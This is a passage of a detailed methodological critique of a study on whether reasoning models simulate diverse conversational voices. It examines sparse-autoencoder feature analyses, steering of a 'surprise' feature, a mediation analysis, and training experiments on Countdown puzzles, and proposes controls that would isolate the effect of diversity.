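Traces A and B have the same coverage, but one feature dominates B, so its entropy is much lower. Trace C uses fewer features than B, but its entropy is slightly higher because it uses them equally.

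The formula printed in the paper uses the raw counts *a<sub>f</sub>* instead of the shares. It would give trace A a score of −32.2 and a trace with twice as many activations in the same proportions a score of −92.1, although the activations are equally evenly spread in both. The reported entropy differences are fractions of a point, which would be implausibly small for raw counts in traces hundreds of words long, so Kim and colleagues probably calculated entropy correctly and misprinted the formula.

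### DeepSeek-R1's traces in another model

To check the judge's results, Kim and colleagues fed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct its own traces and those of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and recorded which features were active at layer 16. DeepSeek-R1's traces had substantially higher coverage and entropy than the rest, for both personality and expertise features. The comparison did not include QwQ-32B or its counterpart.

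This test measures feature activity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it reads DeepSeek-R1's traces. The features respond to the text, which DeepSeek-R1 may have produced in a quite different way. The test is therefore a second analysis of the same text and doesn't show what happens inside DeepSeek-R1.

Trace length is a more serious problem because coverage can only go up as a trace gets longer, and DeepSeek-R1's traces are much longer than the others. Kim and colleagues describe a control for length in their steering experiment but mention none for this comparison, so length alone might produce the difference in coverage. Entropy is less sensitive to length, but it also tends to rise as more of the rare features appear. Comparing only the first 200 words of each trace would largely solve the problem.

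Coverage also depends on the autoencoder. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 autoencoders for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, some with about 32,000 features and others with about 128,000. They confirm that larger autoencoders show feature splitting, in which one feature becomes several more specific ones. A single topic can therefore account for many features, so a count of features isn't a count of separate concepts, let alone voices.

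### Choosing a feature to steer

In the other analysis, Kim and colleagues altered the activity of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B as it wrote and measured how the variety of features changed. To find a feature connected with conversation, they took about 50 passages from SlimPajama, a large collection of general text, that activate each of the 32,768 features. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite classified each passage as a conversation or one person's thought. A feature's "conversation ratio" is the share of its passages classified as conversation.

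Kim and colleagues kept features with a conversation ratio above 50% that were usually active within the first four tokens of a sentence. From these they picked feature 30939, which Gemini-2.5-Pro summarised as "a discourse marker for surprise, realization, or acknowledgment". It is active on words like "Oh!", and on only 0.016% of tokens overall. Its conversation ratio is 65.7%, higher than that of about 99% of all features, though about a third of the passages that activate it are not conversational. They chose it partly because research on human conversation treats expressions of surprise as signs of a change of perspective.

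Steering adds the feature's vector to the model's activity at layer 15:

$$h'_t = h_t + s \cdot d_{30939}$$

Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is the activity at token *t*, *d* is the feature's vector from the autoencoder, and *s* is the strength. A positive *s* pushes the model towards the kind of text that activates the feature, and a negative *s* pushes it away. Kim and colleagues tried strengths from −15 to 15 and dropped the two extremes because they reduced accuracy. They applied the change at every token, so a feature that is normally very rare influenced the writing throughout.

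The model attempted 1,024 Countdown puzzles at steering strengths of −10, 0 and +10. At +10 it solved more puzzles, and its traces activated more varied features. The table gives the increases over the unsteered traces on the same puzzles, adjusted for trace length, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Personality features | Expertise features |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the class | 5,455 | 15,436 |
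| Increase in coverage | 316 (277 to 355) | 391 (314 to 469) |
| Increase as a share of the class | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Increase in entropy | 0.262 (0.227 to 0.298) | 0.096 (0.075 to 0.117) |

If the study used natural logarithms, the entropy increases are equivalent to having about 30% more equally active features for personality and 10% more for expertise. All four increases are statistically clear, although the paper's p-values of less than 10<sup>−323</sup> are too small for t-statistics between 9 and 16.

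Steering increased coverage of personality features proportionally more than coverage of expertise features. If it had activated more features of every kind in the same proportion, expertise would have gained nearly three times as many features as personality, because the class is nearly three times as large. It gained only about a quarter more. This is the best evidence in the experiment that steering does something more specific than make the text varied. But Kim and colleagues give no figure for the nearly 12,000 or more features that they classified as neither personality nor expertise. If coverage of those also rose by 6%, the increase for personality would not be unusual.

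### What the steering changed

The paper's examples suggest that the increase could simply come from the model writing more and trying more ideas. In one puzzle, the model has to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it writes one paragraph that begins "To achieve the target number 75" and gets the answer wrong. With steering at +10, it begins "Okay, so I have this problem", then writes many paragraphs full of "Hmm", "Wait" and "Another idea" before finding that (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) works.

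That opening also appears in unsteered text. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes an unsteered trace by the same model, about an ant on a cube, that begins with the same six words. The model evidently has two styles, the tidy one of an ordinary chat model and the hesitant one it learned from DeepSeek-R1. In the Countdown example, the study's prompt had perhaps left it in the tidy style, and steering seems to have switched it to the hesitant one. If so, the new features would be the ones the hesitant style normally activates, and any other intervention that produced this style would have activated them too.

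Kim and colleagues could test this by starting the unsteered traces with "Okay, so I have this problem" and letting the model continue. If coverage rose about as much as it did with steering, the surprise feature would have no special role. They could also steer with random features, as they did in their analysis of accuracy. Their results on feature variety compare only different strengths of feature 30939. A control is necessary because Ward and colleagues found that even random noise added to this model's activity made it write "Wait" noticeably more often.

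Steering changes the activity at layer 15, and Kim and colleagues measured the features at the same layer. If steering was on during the measurements, the added vector could itself have activated features that point in a similar direction, whatever the text contained. The paper doesn't specify whether steering was on. The increases listed for individual features are modest, so no personality or expertise feature on those lists was permanently switched on. Kim and colleagues could remove the remaining doubt by running the finished traces through the unsteered model and counting the active features again.

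The adjustment for length also has the same weakness as in the main regression, since steered traces may be much longer than unsteered ones.

### From features to voices

Kim and colleagues conclude that the feature results corroborate what the judge found in the traces. That follows only if the variety of active features reflects the variety of voices, and there is little reason to think it does. Features can respond to frustration or financial terms without representing a frustrated character or an economist. One person's diary about work, money and family would activate many personality and expertise features, while two accountants arguing about one invoice might activate few.

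The features that became more active are also weak evidence that the model consulted more kinds of expert. A supplementary table lists 16 of the expertise features, and 13 have descriptions about mathematics, such as "equations or mathematical expressions". One would expect these features to become more active when a model tries more calculations in an arithmetic puzzle.

The other three are about logical transitions, alternative medicine and automotive engineering. The table gives an activation ratio for each feature, which must be the share of either traces or tokens in which it is active. For alternative medicine, the ratio is 0.30 without steering and 0.35 with it. Both figures are far too high for arithmetic puzzles if the feature detected discussions of medicine, so its description must be wrong or incomplete.

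Several of the 16 features in the corresponding personality list concern topics rather than traits. One is "words and phrases related to gambling or casino contexts", which scored 75 out of 100 for personality, perhaps because the prompt includes risk-taking as a trait. Others concern literature and character analysis, or social justice and humanitarian work. A text can mention all of these topics without any change in its writer's personality.

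Two features appear on both lists, with the same numbers and the same activation ratios but different descriptions:

| Feature | Description on the personality list | Description on the expertise list | Ratio before and after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26139 | Phrases related to social interaction and community engagement | Mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties | 0.059, 0.143 |
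| 14476 | References to emotional or sensational themes in narratives | Mentions of quantities and their units in a mathematical context | 0.046, 0.109 |

The mathematical descriptions are much more plausible because the model was solving arithmetic puzzles. These two features are among the three that the paper's main text gives as examples of personality features that steering activated. The third is feature 21065, described as "informal expressions of confusion or frustration regarding societal issues". It could easily respond to the "Hmm" and "Wait" in a hesitant trace, but the puzzles contain no societal issues.

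The double descriptions may exist because the study's software took some descriptions from the wrong autoencoder. Neuronpedia has a second autoencoder, trained partly on mathematical reasoning, for layer 15 of the same model. It also has about 32,000 features, so most feature numbers refer to a different feature in each autoencoder. A mix-up could affect thousands of labels and with them both coverage results. Alternatively, both descriptions may belong to the same feature, in which case at least one of them is a poor guide to what the feature detects. It is unknown how many of the other 32,766 features have the same problem.

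Kim and colleagues could use the human debates they already have to test whether coverage is related to voices. They could take passages of equal length, some with one speaker and some with four, and count the active features in each. If coverage didn't rise with the number of speakers, it couldn't support any claim about voices. They could also use the debates to measure how much coverage depends on the topic.

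### Do features track reasoning or particular words?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that seem to represent reasoning actually do. They studied six models, including DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, and chose the 100 features in each setting that best distinguished reasoning traces from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activate a feature, such as three single tokens, into web text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. In DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, 77 of 100 features did so with one set of reasoning traces and 59 of 100 with another.

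Some features passed that test, and Ma and colleagues gave 248 of them to Gemini 3 Pro. For each one, Gemini guessed what the feature detects, wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and reworded real reasoning so that the meaning stayed the same but the feature no longer activated. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out".

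Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for this. Suppose reasoning text always contains a fixed cue, such as "wait", along with a line of thought that varies. The cue lies in one direction of the model's activity, while the line of thought is spread over many. An autoencoder that penalises active features discards anything below a certain size. If the cue and the line of thought each have a total strength of 1 and the cut-off is 0.25, the cue is kept. But if the line of thought is spread over 100 directions, its typical strength in each is only 0.1, so almost all of it is lost. The remaining features represent the cue, even though the model's activity contained both.

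Ma and colleagues tested candidate reasoning features, not personality or expertise features, and they note that reasoning may be spread over many features, with no single one capturing it. But the labels in Kim and colleagues' study haven't passed a comparable test, and their central feature is described as a marker that responds to words like "Oh!". Inserting "Oh!" into an essay by one author would probably activate it without adding a second voice. Ma and colleagues warn that steering such a feature can make a model write the cue more often, which changes its style but doesn't show that the feature represents reasoning.

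Ward and colleagues' work is evidence on the other side. They looked for a direction connected with backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach for another. They computed it from the activity of the original Llama-3.1-8B as it processed the traces, using the 8 to 13 tokens before the change of approach, before any "Wait" appears. Adding this direction to DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B made it backtrack more, although the direction doesn't directly raise the probability of writing "wait" or "but". So something in the model's activity, beyond the word itself, prepares for a change of approach. But the direction is only part of the mechanism, because it is present throughout the text and doesn't reliably coincide with backtracking.

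*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) models reasoning as switching between a small number of internal states. An algorithm finds these states from the model's activity alone, without descriptions of features. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, training for reasoning made the pattern of switches more differentiated than in the base models. This supports the idea that reasoning models divide their work into more distinct modes. The idea fits roles such as planner and verifier quite well, but a mode of reasoning doesn't have to involve a personality.

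### Personality as a direction

There are better ways to look for personality inside a model than reading descriptions of features. One is the persona vector, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes as a direction in a model's activity that corresponds to a trait. To find one for extraversion, researchers prompt the model to be outgoing, prompt it to be reserved, and subtract the average activity in the second case from the average in the first. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for each of the Big Five and scales the result to length 1:

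$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{h}_{\text{neg}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The product μ · *h* measures how far an activity *h* points towards the trait. Kim and colleagues cite research on persona vectors as a reason to expect personality in a model's activity, but they didn't use the method.

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*, used a sparse autoencoder to study personality traits in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the model that Kim and colleagues steered. They had the model write 12,000 social media updates with different levels of each trait, then ranked the autoencoder's features by how much their activity differed between high-level and low-level text. Examples of a trait are much stronger evidence for linking a feature to it than a match with a one-line description. But Ma and colleagues' objection applies to this kind of comparison too. One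 update written to be high in neuroticism reads "I just want to scream. This week is a nightmare." A feature that responds to it may represent an anxious personality or only words like "scream".

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) used finer scores. Llama-3.3-70B answered a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, and then answered general questions in character. A regression found the direction at each layer that best predicted each trait score. These directions also separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of a trait, even though the adjectives weren't in the questionnaire. Using the directions to change the model's behaviour shifted its choices between fixed statements but had little influence on its open-ended writing.

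Detecting a trait is more important than producing it when studying the voices. Researchers could measure every turn in a trace along the five directions and use those measurements, instead of the questionnaire, to calculate the spread between voices. They could also rewrite all the turns in the same neutral tone to see how much of the spread depends on wording.

The five measurements might not be independent. Frising and Balcells found little overlap between their directions, but *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work from the same year by Bhandari and colleagues in which the Big Five steering directions depended on one another. If agreeableness and neuroticism overlap inside a model, a single hesitant, fault-finding manner could raise the diversity of both.

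## What the study shows about diversity and accuracy

Kim and colleagues did not test whether traces with more varied voices are more often correct. Their statistical model of accuracy includes conversational behaviours, socio-emotional roles and cognitive strategies such as checking a result, but no measure of diversity in personality or expertise. None of the eleven supplementary tables compares the diversity scores of correct and incorrect traces.

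Kim and colleagues already had most of the data needed to test whether diversity improves accuracy. The judge had profiled the voices in every trace, and the researchers had marked the answers to 7,738 of the 8,262 problems (all except IFEval's, which are hard to mark). But adding diversity to their existing statistical model wouldn't show much about its effect on accuracy. Most of the instruction-tuned models' traces probably have a single voice and therefore a diversity of zero. A high score mainly indicates that a reasoning model wrote the trace, and reasoning models may be more accurate for other reasons.

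A fairer test would have one reasoning model attempt each problem perhaps 20 times and compare the attempts:

$$C_{ia} = \mu_i + \kappa_{N_{ia}} + \beta P_{ia} + \gamma \log L_{ia} + \varepsilon_{ia}$$

*C* is 1 if attempt *a* at problem *i* is correct and 0 otherwise. *P* is the diversity of the voices, and *L* is the length of the trace. μ is a baseline for each problem, and κ is a baseline for each number of voices *N*. A positive β would mean that attempts with more varied voices succeed more often, even on the same problem. The study has only one trace per model for each problem, so testing this would require new traces.

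What the study offers instead is indirect evidence from a mediation analysis, a steering experiment and some training experiments.

### The mediation analysis

Mediation analysis takes a difference between two groups and divides it into parts that pass through measured intermediate steps, called mediators, and a remainder. Here the difference is in accuracy, and the mediators are counts of what happens in the traces. Kim and colleagues used a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions estimated together:

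$$\text{Social}_k = \lambda_k R + \varepsilon_k$$

$$\text{Cog}_c = \phi_c R + \sum_k \psi_{ck}\,\text{Social}_k + \varepsilon_c$$

$$\text{Correct} = \beta_D R + \sum_k \delta_k\,\text{Social}_k + \sum_c \theta_c\,\text{Cog}_c + \beta_L \log L + \varepsilon$$

*R* is 1 if a reasoning model wrote the trace and 0 if an instruction-tuned model did. The eight social counts are the four conversational behaviours and the four families of roles from Bales's scheme. The four cognitive counts are verification (checking a result against the target), backtracking (giving up an approach and trying another), subgoal setting, and backward chaining (working back from the target).

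Multiplying the coefficients along a path gives its contribution. For example, reasoning models' traces contain 4.013 more question-and-answer sequences on average, and each one goes with accuracy that is 0.009 higher. This path therefore contributes 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. The paper's text reports these totals:

| Path from reasoning model to accuracy | Calculation | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
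| Direct, through no measured behaviour | β<sub>D</sub> | 0.06 |
| Through social behaviours | Sum of λδ | 0.07 |
| Through cognitive strategies | Sum of φθ | −0.00 (not significant) |
| Through social behaviours, then cognitive strategies | Sum of λψθ | 0.01 |
| Total | Sum of the four paths | 0.26 |

The four parts add up to 0.14, not 0.26. The mismatch probably comes from the direct effect, which the supplementary table of full estimates gives as 0.253. The other coefficients in that table reproduce the remaining paths quite well, at about 0.08, 0.00 and 0.01. But a direct effect of 0.253 makes the total about 0.33, which doesn't match 0.26 either.

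The direct effect determines how much of the accuracy advantage the social behaviours explain. If it is 0.253, the two paths that involve these behaviours make up 0.08 of the total 0.33, or 24%, which is consistent with the "more than 20%" in one of the paper's figure captions. If it is 0.06, they make up 57%, close to the "over 60%" in the abstract on Google's site, where Kim and colleagues may have used an earlier version of the same calculation.

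The table is probably more reliable, since the caption matches it. If so, about three-quarters of the advantage is unrelated to any behaviour the judge counted. The arXiv abstract is hard to reconcile with this, because it attributes the accuracy advantage to the behaviours and roles without mentioning a remainder. The abstract on the ICML site does the same, and in it Kim and colleagues describe them as "together accounting for the accuracy advantage".

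### Agreement and conflict in the accuracy model

The supplementary estimates suggest that conflict of perspectives is not among the more useful behaviours, though it should be if varied voices help a model by challenging one another. In the table below, the last column is the product of the first two, and all figures are approximate because the published coefficients have only three decimals.

| Behaviour or role | Extra instances per trace in reasoning models | Accuracy per instance (percentage points) | Contribution (percentage points) |
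|---|---|---|---|
| Positive roles | 4.0 | +2.0 | +8.0 |
| Question and answer | 4.0 | +0.9 | +3.6 |
| Asking | 3.3 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.3 |
| Reconciliation | 1.7 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 |
| Negative roles | 9.2 | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.9 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 2.8 | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| Perspective shift | 3.3 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Giving | 46.8 | Just below 0 (not significant) | Between 0 and −2.3 |

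Conflicts and perspective shifts are both associated with slightly lower accuracy. The positive roles, which in these traces are nearly all agreement, contribute the most.

Success may produce agreement and failure may produce conflict, so the results don't show that agreeing makes a model more accurate. A model that has just found the answer tends to write something like "Yes, that's it!", while one that can't find it keeps objecting to its own attempts. The analysis gives each problem its own baseline, which accounts for problems that are hard for every model, but not for a particular attempt that goes badly. The same problem affects the whole analysis, including the results that favour the paper's theory.

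*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models from seven families on six benchmarks. Self-correction appears in roughly 21–55% of the reasoning models' responses and 3–15% of the others', and the gap for acknowledged uncertainty is similar. This is good independent evidence for the first step of a mediation path, that reasoning models hesitate and correct themselves more. The second step, that these behaviours lead to correct answers, is doubtful.

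The comparison groups are also less well matched here than elsewhere in the study. The table's labels mention only DeepSeek-R1, but the analysis pools it with QwQ-32B and compares the two with all four instruction-tuned models. The published averages confirm this, with 6.71 question-and-answer sequences per trace for the two reasoning models and 2.70 for the other four, a difference of 4.01. One of those four, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is far smaller than either reasoning model, so part of the direct effect may reflect model size.

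Another problem is that trace length appears in the equation for accuracy but not in the equations for the social behaviours, whose λ coefficients are plain differences in counts. Every extra question that fits into a longer trace therefore counts in the reasoning models' favour. With the counts held constant, a trace twice as long is associated with accuracy about 9 points lower, but none of the four paths includes this effect.

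Adjusting for length matters most for conflict. In the regression that does adjust for length, conflict didn't differ reliably between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.127). The mediation analysis still treats 2.8 extra conflicts per trace as a feature of reasoning models.

The differences in the other three conversational behaviours survive that adjustment. The same regression gives these results for the roles:

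| Family of roles | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | 0.189 | 0.200 |
| Giving | −0.009 | −0.008 |
| Positive | 0.278 | 0.312 |
| Negative | 0.162 | 0.450 |

The clearest difference in the raw counts is in requests for information. DeepSeek-R1's traces contain an average of 2.67 requests, while DeepSeek-V3's contain 0.01. The counts for giving information hardly differ because almost every trace contains more than one instance of it.

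### Conversation on harder problems

Kim and colleagues also found more conversational behaviour on harder problems. They measured difficulty in two ways: by the judge's rating from 1 to 7, and by how many of the four instruction-tuned models gave a wrong answer. The two measures have a rank correlation of 0.53. A selection of tasks shows the pattern and some exceptions:

| Task | Difficulty rating | Questions and answers | Perspective shifts | Conflicts | Reconciliations |
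|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, main set | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| MATH, intermediate algebra | 4.8 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| BigBench Hard, logical fallacies | 4.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| MATH, probability | 4.1 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| BigBench Hard, Boolean expressions | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| BigBench Hard, logical deduction | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

Logical deduction has the lowest difficulty rating of any task in the supplementary table, but its traces contain nearly as many conflicts as those for hard probability problems. These puzzles ask for the order of several objects, and a natural way to solve them is to try an order and reject it if it contradicts a clue. The amount of conflict therefore depends on the kind of task as well as its difficulty.

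Harder problems also produce longer traces, and Kim and colleagues mention no adjustment for length in this comparison. They conclude that models use conversational reasoning when they need it, but such reasoning could also be a by-product of failing to make progress. They don't report whether the voices' personalities or expertise vary more on harder problems, which would be more relevant to diversity.

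### Steering and accuracy

Steering is better evidence than mediation because it intervenes in the model. Kim and colleagues strengthened or weakened feature 30939, the marker of surprise, in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B as it worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles. The model solved 27.1% of the puzzles without steering, 54.8% at a strength of +10 and 23.8% at −10. The doubling of accuracy at +10 is a large effect that chance can't explain with this many puzzles.

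The researchers also tested 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, each on 16 random puzzles. The conversational features did 4.2 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8). Feature 30939 did far better than either group, so most of its effect must come from something more specific than its connection with conversation.

Even the 4.2 points may have little to do with conversation. To count as conversational, a random feature only needed to have an above-average conversation ratio and be active near the start of sentences. The description of the non-conversational group does not include the second condition. Words at the start of a sentence, such as "Alternatively" and "So", often determine what the sentence will do. Features that affect those words could change a model's reasoning more than other features, even if they are unrelated to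 conversation. A fair control would use non-conversational features that are also active near the start of sentences.

The judge counted the behaviours in the steered traces. Its results, alongside the changes in accuracy, are informative:

| Change from the unsteered model | Strength −10 | Strength +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (percentage points) | −3.3 | +27.7 |
| Questions and answers | −0.83 | +2.20 |
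| Perspective shifts | −0.97 | +1.16 |
| Conflicts of perspectives | −1.35 | +1.06 |
| Reconciliations | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Verification | −2.30 | +5.82 |
| Backtracking | −1.14 | +0.88 |
| Subgoal setting | −0.17 | +0.62 |
| Backward chaining | −0.35 | +0.81 |

Negative steering removed more conflicts than positive steering added, yet accuracy hardly fell. If conflict made the model accurate, accuracy should have fallen more. It may have fallen so little because the puzzles the unsteered model can solve are easy ones that don't require much debate. Even so, the pattern doesn't show that conflict plays a special role.

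Verification rose more than any other behaviour, and in Countdown it is close to a count of attempts. The judge's instructions give "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22" as an example, and a model can write such a sentence after every combination it tries. The steered model may therefore solve more puzzles simply because it tries more combinations. As a hypothetical example, if each attempt had a 5% chance of success, six attempts would solve about 27% of puzzles and 15 would solve about 54%. Persistence alone could thus double accuracy without any change in the simulated voices.

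Kim and colleagues fitted another structural equation model to the steering results and found a direct effect of 0.228 on accuracy and an indirect effect of 0.066 through the cognitive strategies. They conclude that conversational features help partly by supporting these strategies and partly by directly "enabling more effective exploration of the solution space". But "direct" only means that the effect didn't pass through the four counted strategies. It could include the effects of longer traces or of the switch to the hesitant style that the language model learned from DeepSeek-R1.

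Steering at +10 also activated a wider range of personality and expertise features, which Kim and colleagues present as support for the role of diversity. But an intervention can have two effects without one causing the other. They don't report whether the steered traces with the widest range of features were the ones that solved the puzzles, and they give no personality or expertise profiles for the voices in the steered traces.

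A better experiment would change the supposed cause of accuracy while keeping the other effects of steering. For example, it could allow the steered and unsteered models the same number of attempts at each puzzle. If the steered model still did better, its attempts would have to be better or more varied. Even then, the result would concern the variety of solutions, not differences among the voices, because a single systematic solver can also produce varied solutions.

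A smaller weakness is that Kim and colleagues used a language model, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, to judge whether the final value matched the target. A short program could have checked this exactly, along with the rule that each number may appear only once.

### Rewarding correct answers

In the training experiments, Kim and colleagues started with Qwen-2.5-3B, a base model with no instruction-tuning. They trained it on Countdown for 250 steps with this reward:

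$$\text{Reward} = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{format}$$

The accuracy reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The format reward is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and its answer between the required tags. The reward does not measure conversation, personality or expertise. During training, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and the model asked and answered more questions and expressed more conflicts in its reasoning. Perspective shifts rose until about step 160 and then declined. Reconciliation barely increased, which Kim and colleagues interpret as approaches competing rather than combining.

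This is reasonable evidence that rewarding correct answers can increase conversational behaviours. It is weaker evidence that those behaviours improve accuracy, because anything else that grows during training would also rise with accuracy. Verification increased more than any other cognitive strategy, so greater persistence could again explain the improvement.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has. They built hybrids in which a base model writes the text and a reasoning model determines when to steer it towards a certain behaviour, such as checking a step. With models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the performance gap between the base model and the reasoning model, although they steered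 only about 5–12% of tokens. On this account, Qwen-2.5-3B could already write "Let's try another approach", which is common in human writing, and learned to do so at useful moments without needing to develop a society.

The hybrids recovered much less of the gap, only about 11%, for models that had learned from another model's reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, which Kim and colleagues steered, is one of these models, so its response to steering may not carry over to models trained by reinforcement learning. The hybrids recovered about 20% of the gap for QwQ-32B, which, according to Venhoff and colleagues, was trained on examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B had the largest diversity differences in the study, but because of this earlier training, it is not clear evidence that the voices emerge from rewards alone.

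The evidence that personality differences emerged during training consists of two printed traces. The judge found one voice in a trace from step 40 and two in a trace from step 120, with these profiles:

| Trait | Step 40, only voice | Step 120, calculator | Step 120, evaluator | Diversity at step 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Agreeableness | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
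| Conscientiousness | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Neuroticism | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Openness | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.75 |

The two voices differ moderately in openness but are otherwise much alike, and they lack the extraversion and neuroticism that the main text mentions. The profile from step 40 has a similar mismatch. A figure caption describes its openness as "moderately high", but the table lists it as 1.5, near the bottom of the scale. The figure may show averages over many traces or a different run of the judge, though the paper doesn't state this.

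The examples also can't illustrate a link between voices and success, because the model fails to solve the puzzle in both traces. At step 40, it has to make 29 from 53, 12, 64 and 28, and it settles on 53 − 12 − 3, which equals 38 and uses a number it wasn't given. A correct answer is 53 + 28 − 64 + 12. At step 120, it gives up on a puzzle that has a solution.

Kim and colleagues could have measured diversity throughout the training. Every ten steps, they had the model attempt 1,024 validation puzzles and counted conversational behaviours in the resulting traces. Running the judge's personality and expertise prompt on the same traces would show whether diversity rises, and whether it does so before or after accuracy. If diversity rose only after accuracy improved, it is very unlikely to have caused the improvement.

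### Fine-tuning on dialogues and monologues

The last experiment comes closest to testing diversity, because its training text contains personas with different personalities and expertise. Kim and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct write dialogues in which two, three or four "thinkers" solve a problem together. They selected 600 that reached the correct answer, 200 for each group size, and had the same model write ordinary step-by-step solutions to the same problems. They fine-tuned one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 of the dialogues and another on the matching step-by-step solutions. Both copies then went through the same reinforcement learning on Countdown.

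| Model | Training step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

The dialogues gave both models an early advantage, but it is unclear whether they led to better final results. The main text says the dialogue models reached "higher asymptotic accuracy", while a figure caption says the two versions eventually converged. For Qwen-2.5-3B, even the copy without fine-tuning caught up in the end.

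The study may understate the advantage of training Qwen-2.5-3B on dialogues. In the printed examples, the monologues use the tags that earn the format reward, but the dialogues use different ones, so the copy trained on dialogues may have had to learn a new format first. However, Kim and colleagues don't report repeating the training runs. Reinforcement learning can go faster or slower by chance, and testing on 1,024 puzzles doesn't remove that variation.

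If the advantage is real, diversity is only one possible reason for it. No condition used dialogues between identical personas, and the dialogues differ from the monologues in several other ways. The dialogue prompt specifies a "realistic, back-and-forth conversation", discourages politeness and mentions that disagreements can help. The monologue prompt specifies only step-by-step reasoning. The dialogues are therefore more likely to contain mistakes followed by corrections, which a model can learn from without learning anything about personalities.

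In one of the printed examples, the solver has to find two numbers and considers the factor pairs (1, 14) and (2, 7). In the dialogue, a "meticulous mathematician" wrongly rejects the second pair, an intuitive problem solver objects ("Wait a second"), and the mathematician accepts the correction. In the monologue, the single solver accepts both pairs immediately, so only the dialogue shows how to recover from an error. The personas contribute little to this, since the mistake comes from the character described as meticulous.

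In the other two examples, the assigned differences are barely visible. In one, a fashion designer and a mathematician count the ways to dress five models in three outfits, and the designer comments on permutations. In the other, a puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, a mathematician, an engineer and a creative thinker take turns describing the next swap. Nobody disagrees or tries another method. If all three had been mathematicians, the conversation could have been almost the same.

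These examples come from number theory, combinatorics and logic, but the methods section describes the dialogues as solutions to Countdown problems, so how much Countdown practice the fine-tuning provided is unclear. For Llama-3.2-3B, Kim and colleagues also joined all the speakers' reasoning into a single block. If this removed the speaker markers, this model, which had the largest reported advantage, learned from text in which the personas were harder to tell apart.

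In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on Countdown dialogues, then trained them to judge 23,299 fact-checked political claims from the website PolitiFact. These models improved faster at first than models without fine-tuning. But the test didn't include models fine-tuned on monologues, so fine-tuning on any worked solutions might have had the same effect.

Kim and colleagues also report that training on dialogues helped more than training on answers alone, even when the dialogues led to wrong answers. This result appears in the abstract on Google's site but not in the arXiv version. It would suggest that models learn a way of working, rather than solutions, from the dialogues. Useful habits might include checking, starting again or considering a second opinion, but the result doesn't show which of these help.

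### An experiment that would isolate diversity

The published comparison changes almost everything at once. To find out what diversity contributes, researchers would need to add one ingredient at a time:

| Condition | Speakers | Mistakes and corrections | Differences between speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One | Few | None |
| B | One | Many | None |
| C | Several | Many | None: identical personas |
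| D | Several | Many | Personality |
| E | Several | Many | Expertise |
| F | Several | Many | Personality and expertise |

Kim and colleagues essentially compared A with F. The difference between A and B would measure how much seeing mistakes corrected helps, and the difference between B and C would measure how much having speakers helps. Only a comparison of D, E or F with C would show what diversity adds. Conditions B to F would need about the same problems, text length, number of turns and number of corrections, because a difference in any of these could also produce a gain.

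The average personality should also stay the same. Two speakers who both score 3 for agreeableness have a diversity of 0, while speakers who score 1 and 5 have the same average and a diversity of 2. If researchers compared a pair of easy-going speakers with a pair containing one easy-going speaker and one critic, they would change both the average and the diversity, and any benefit might come simply from having a critic.

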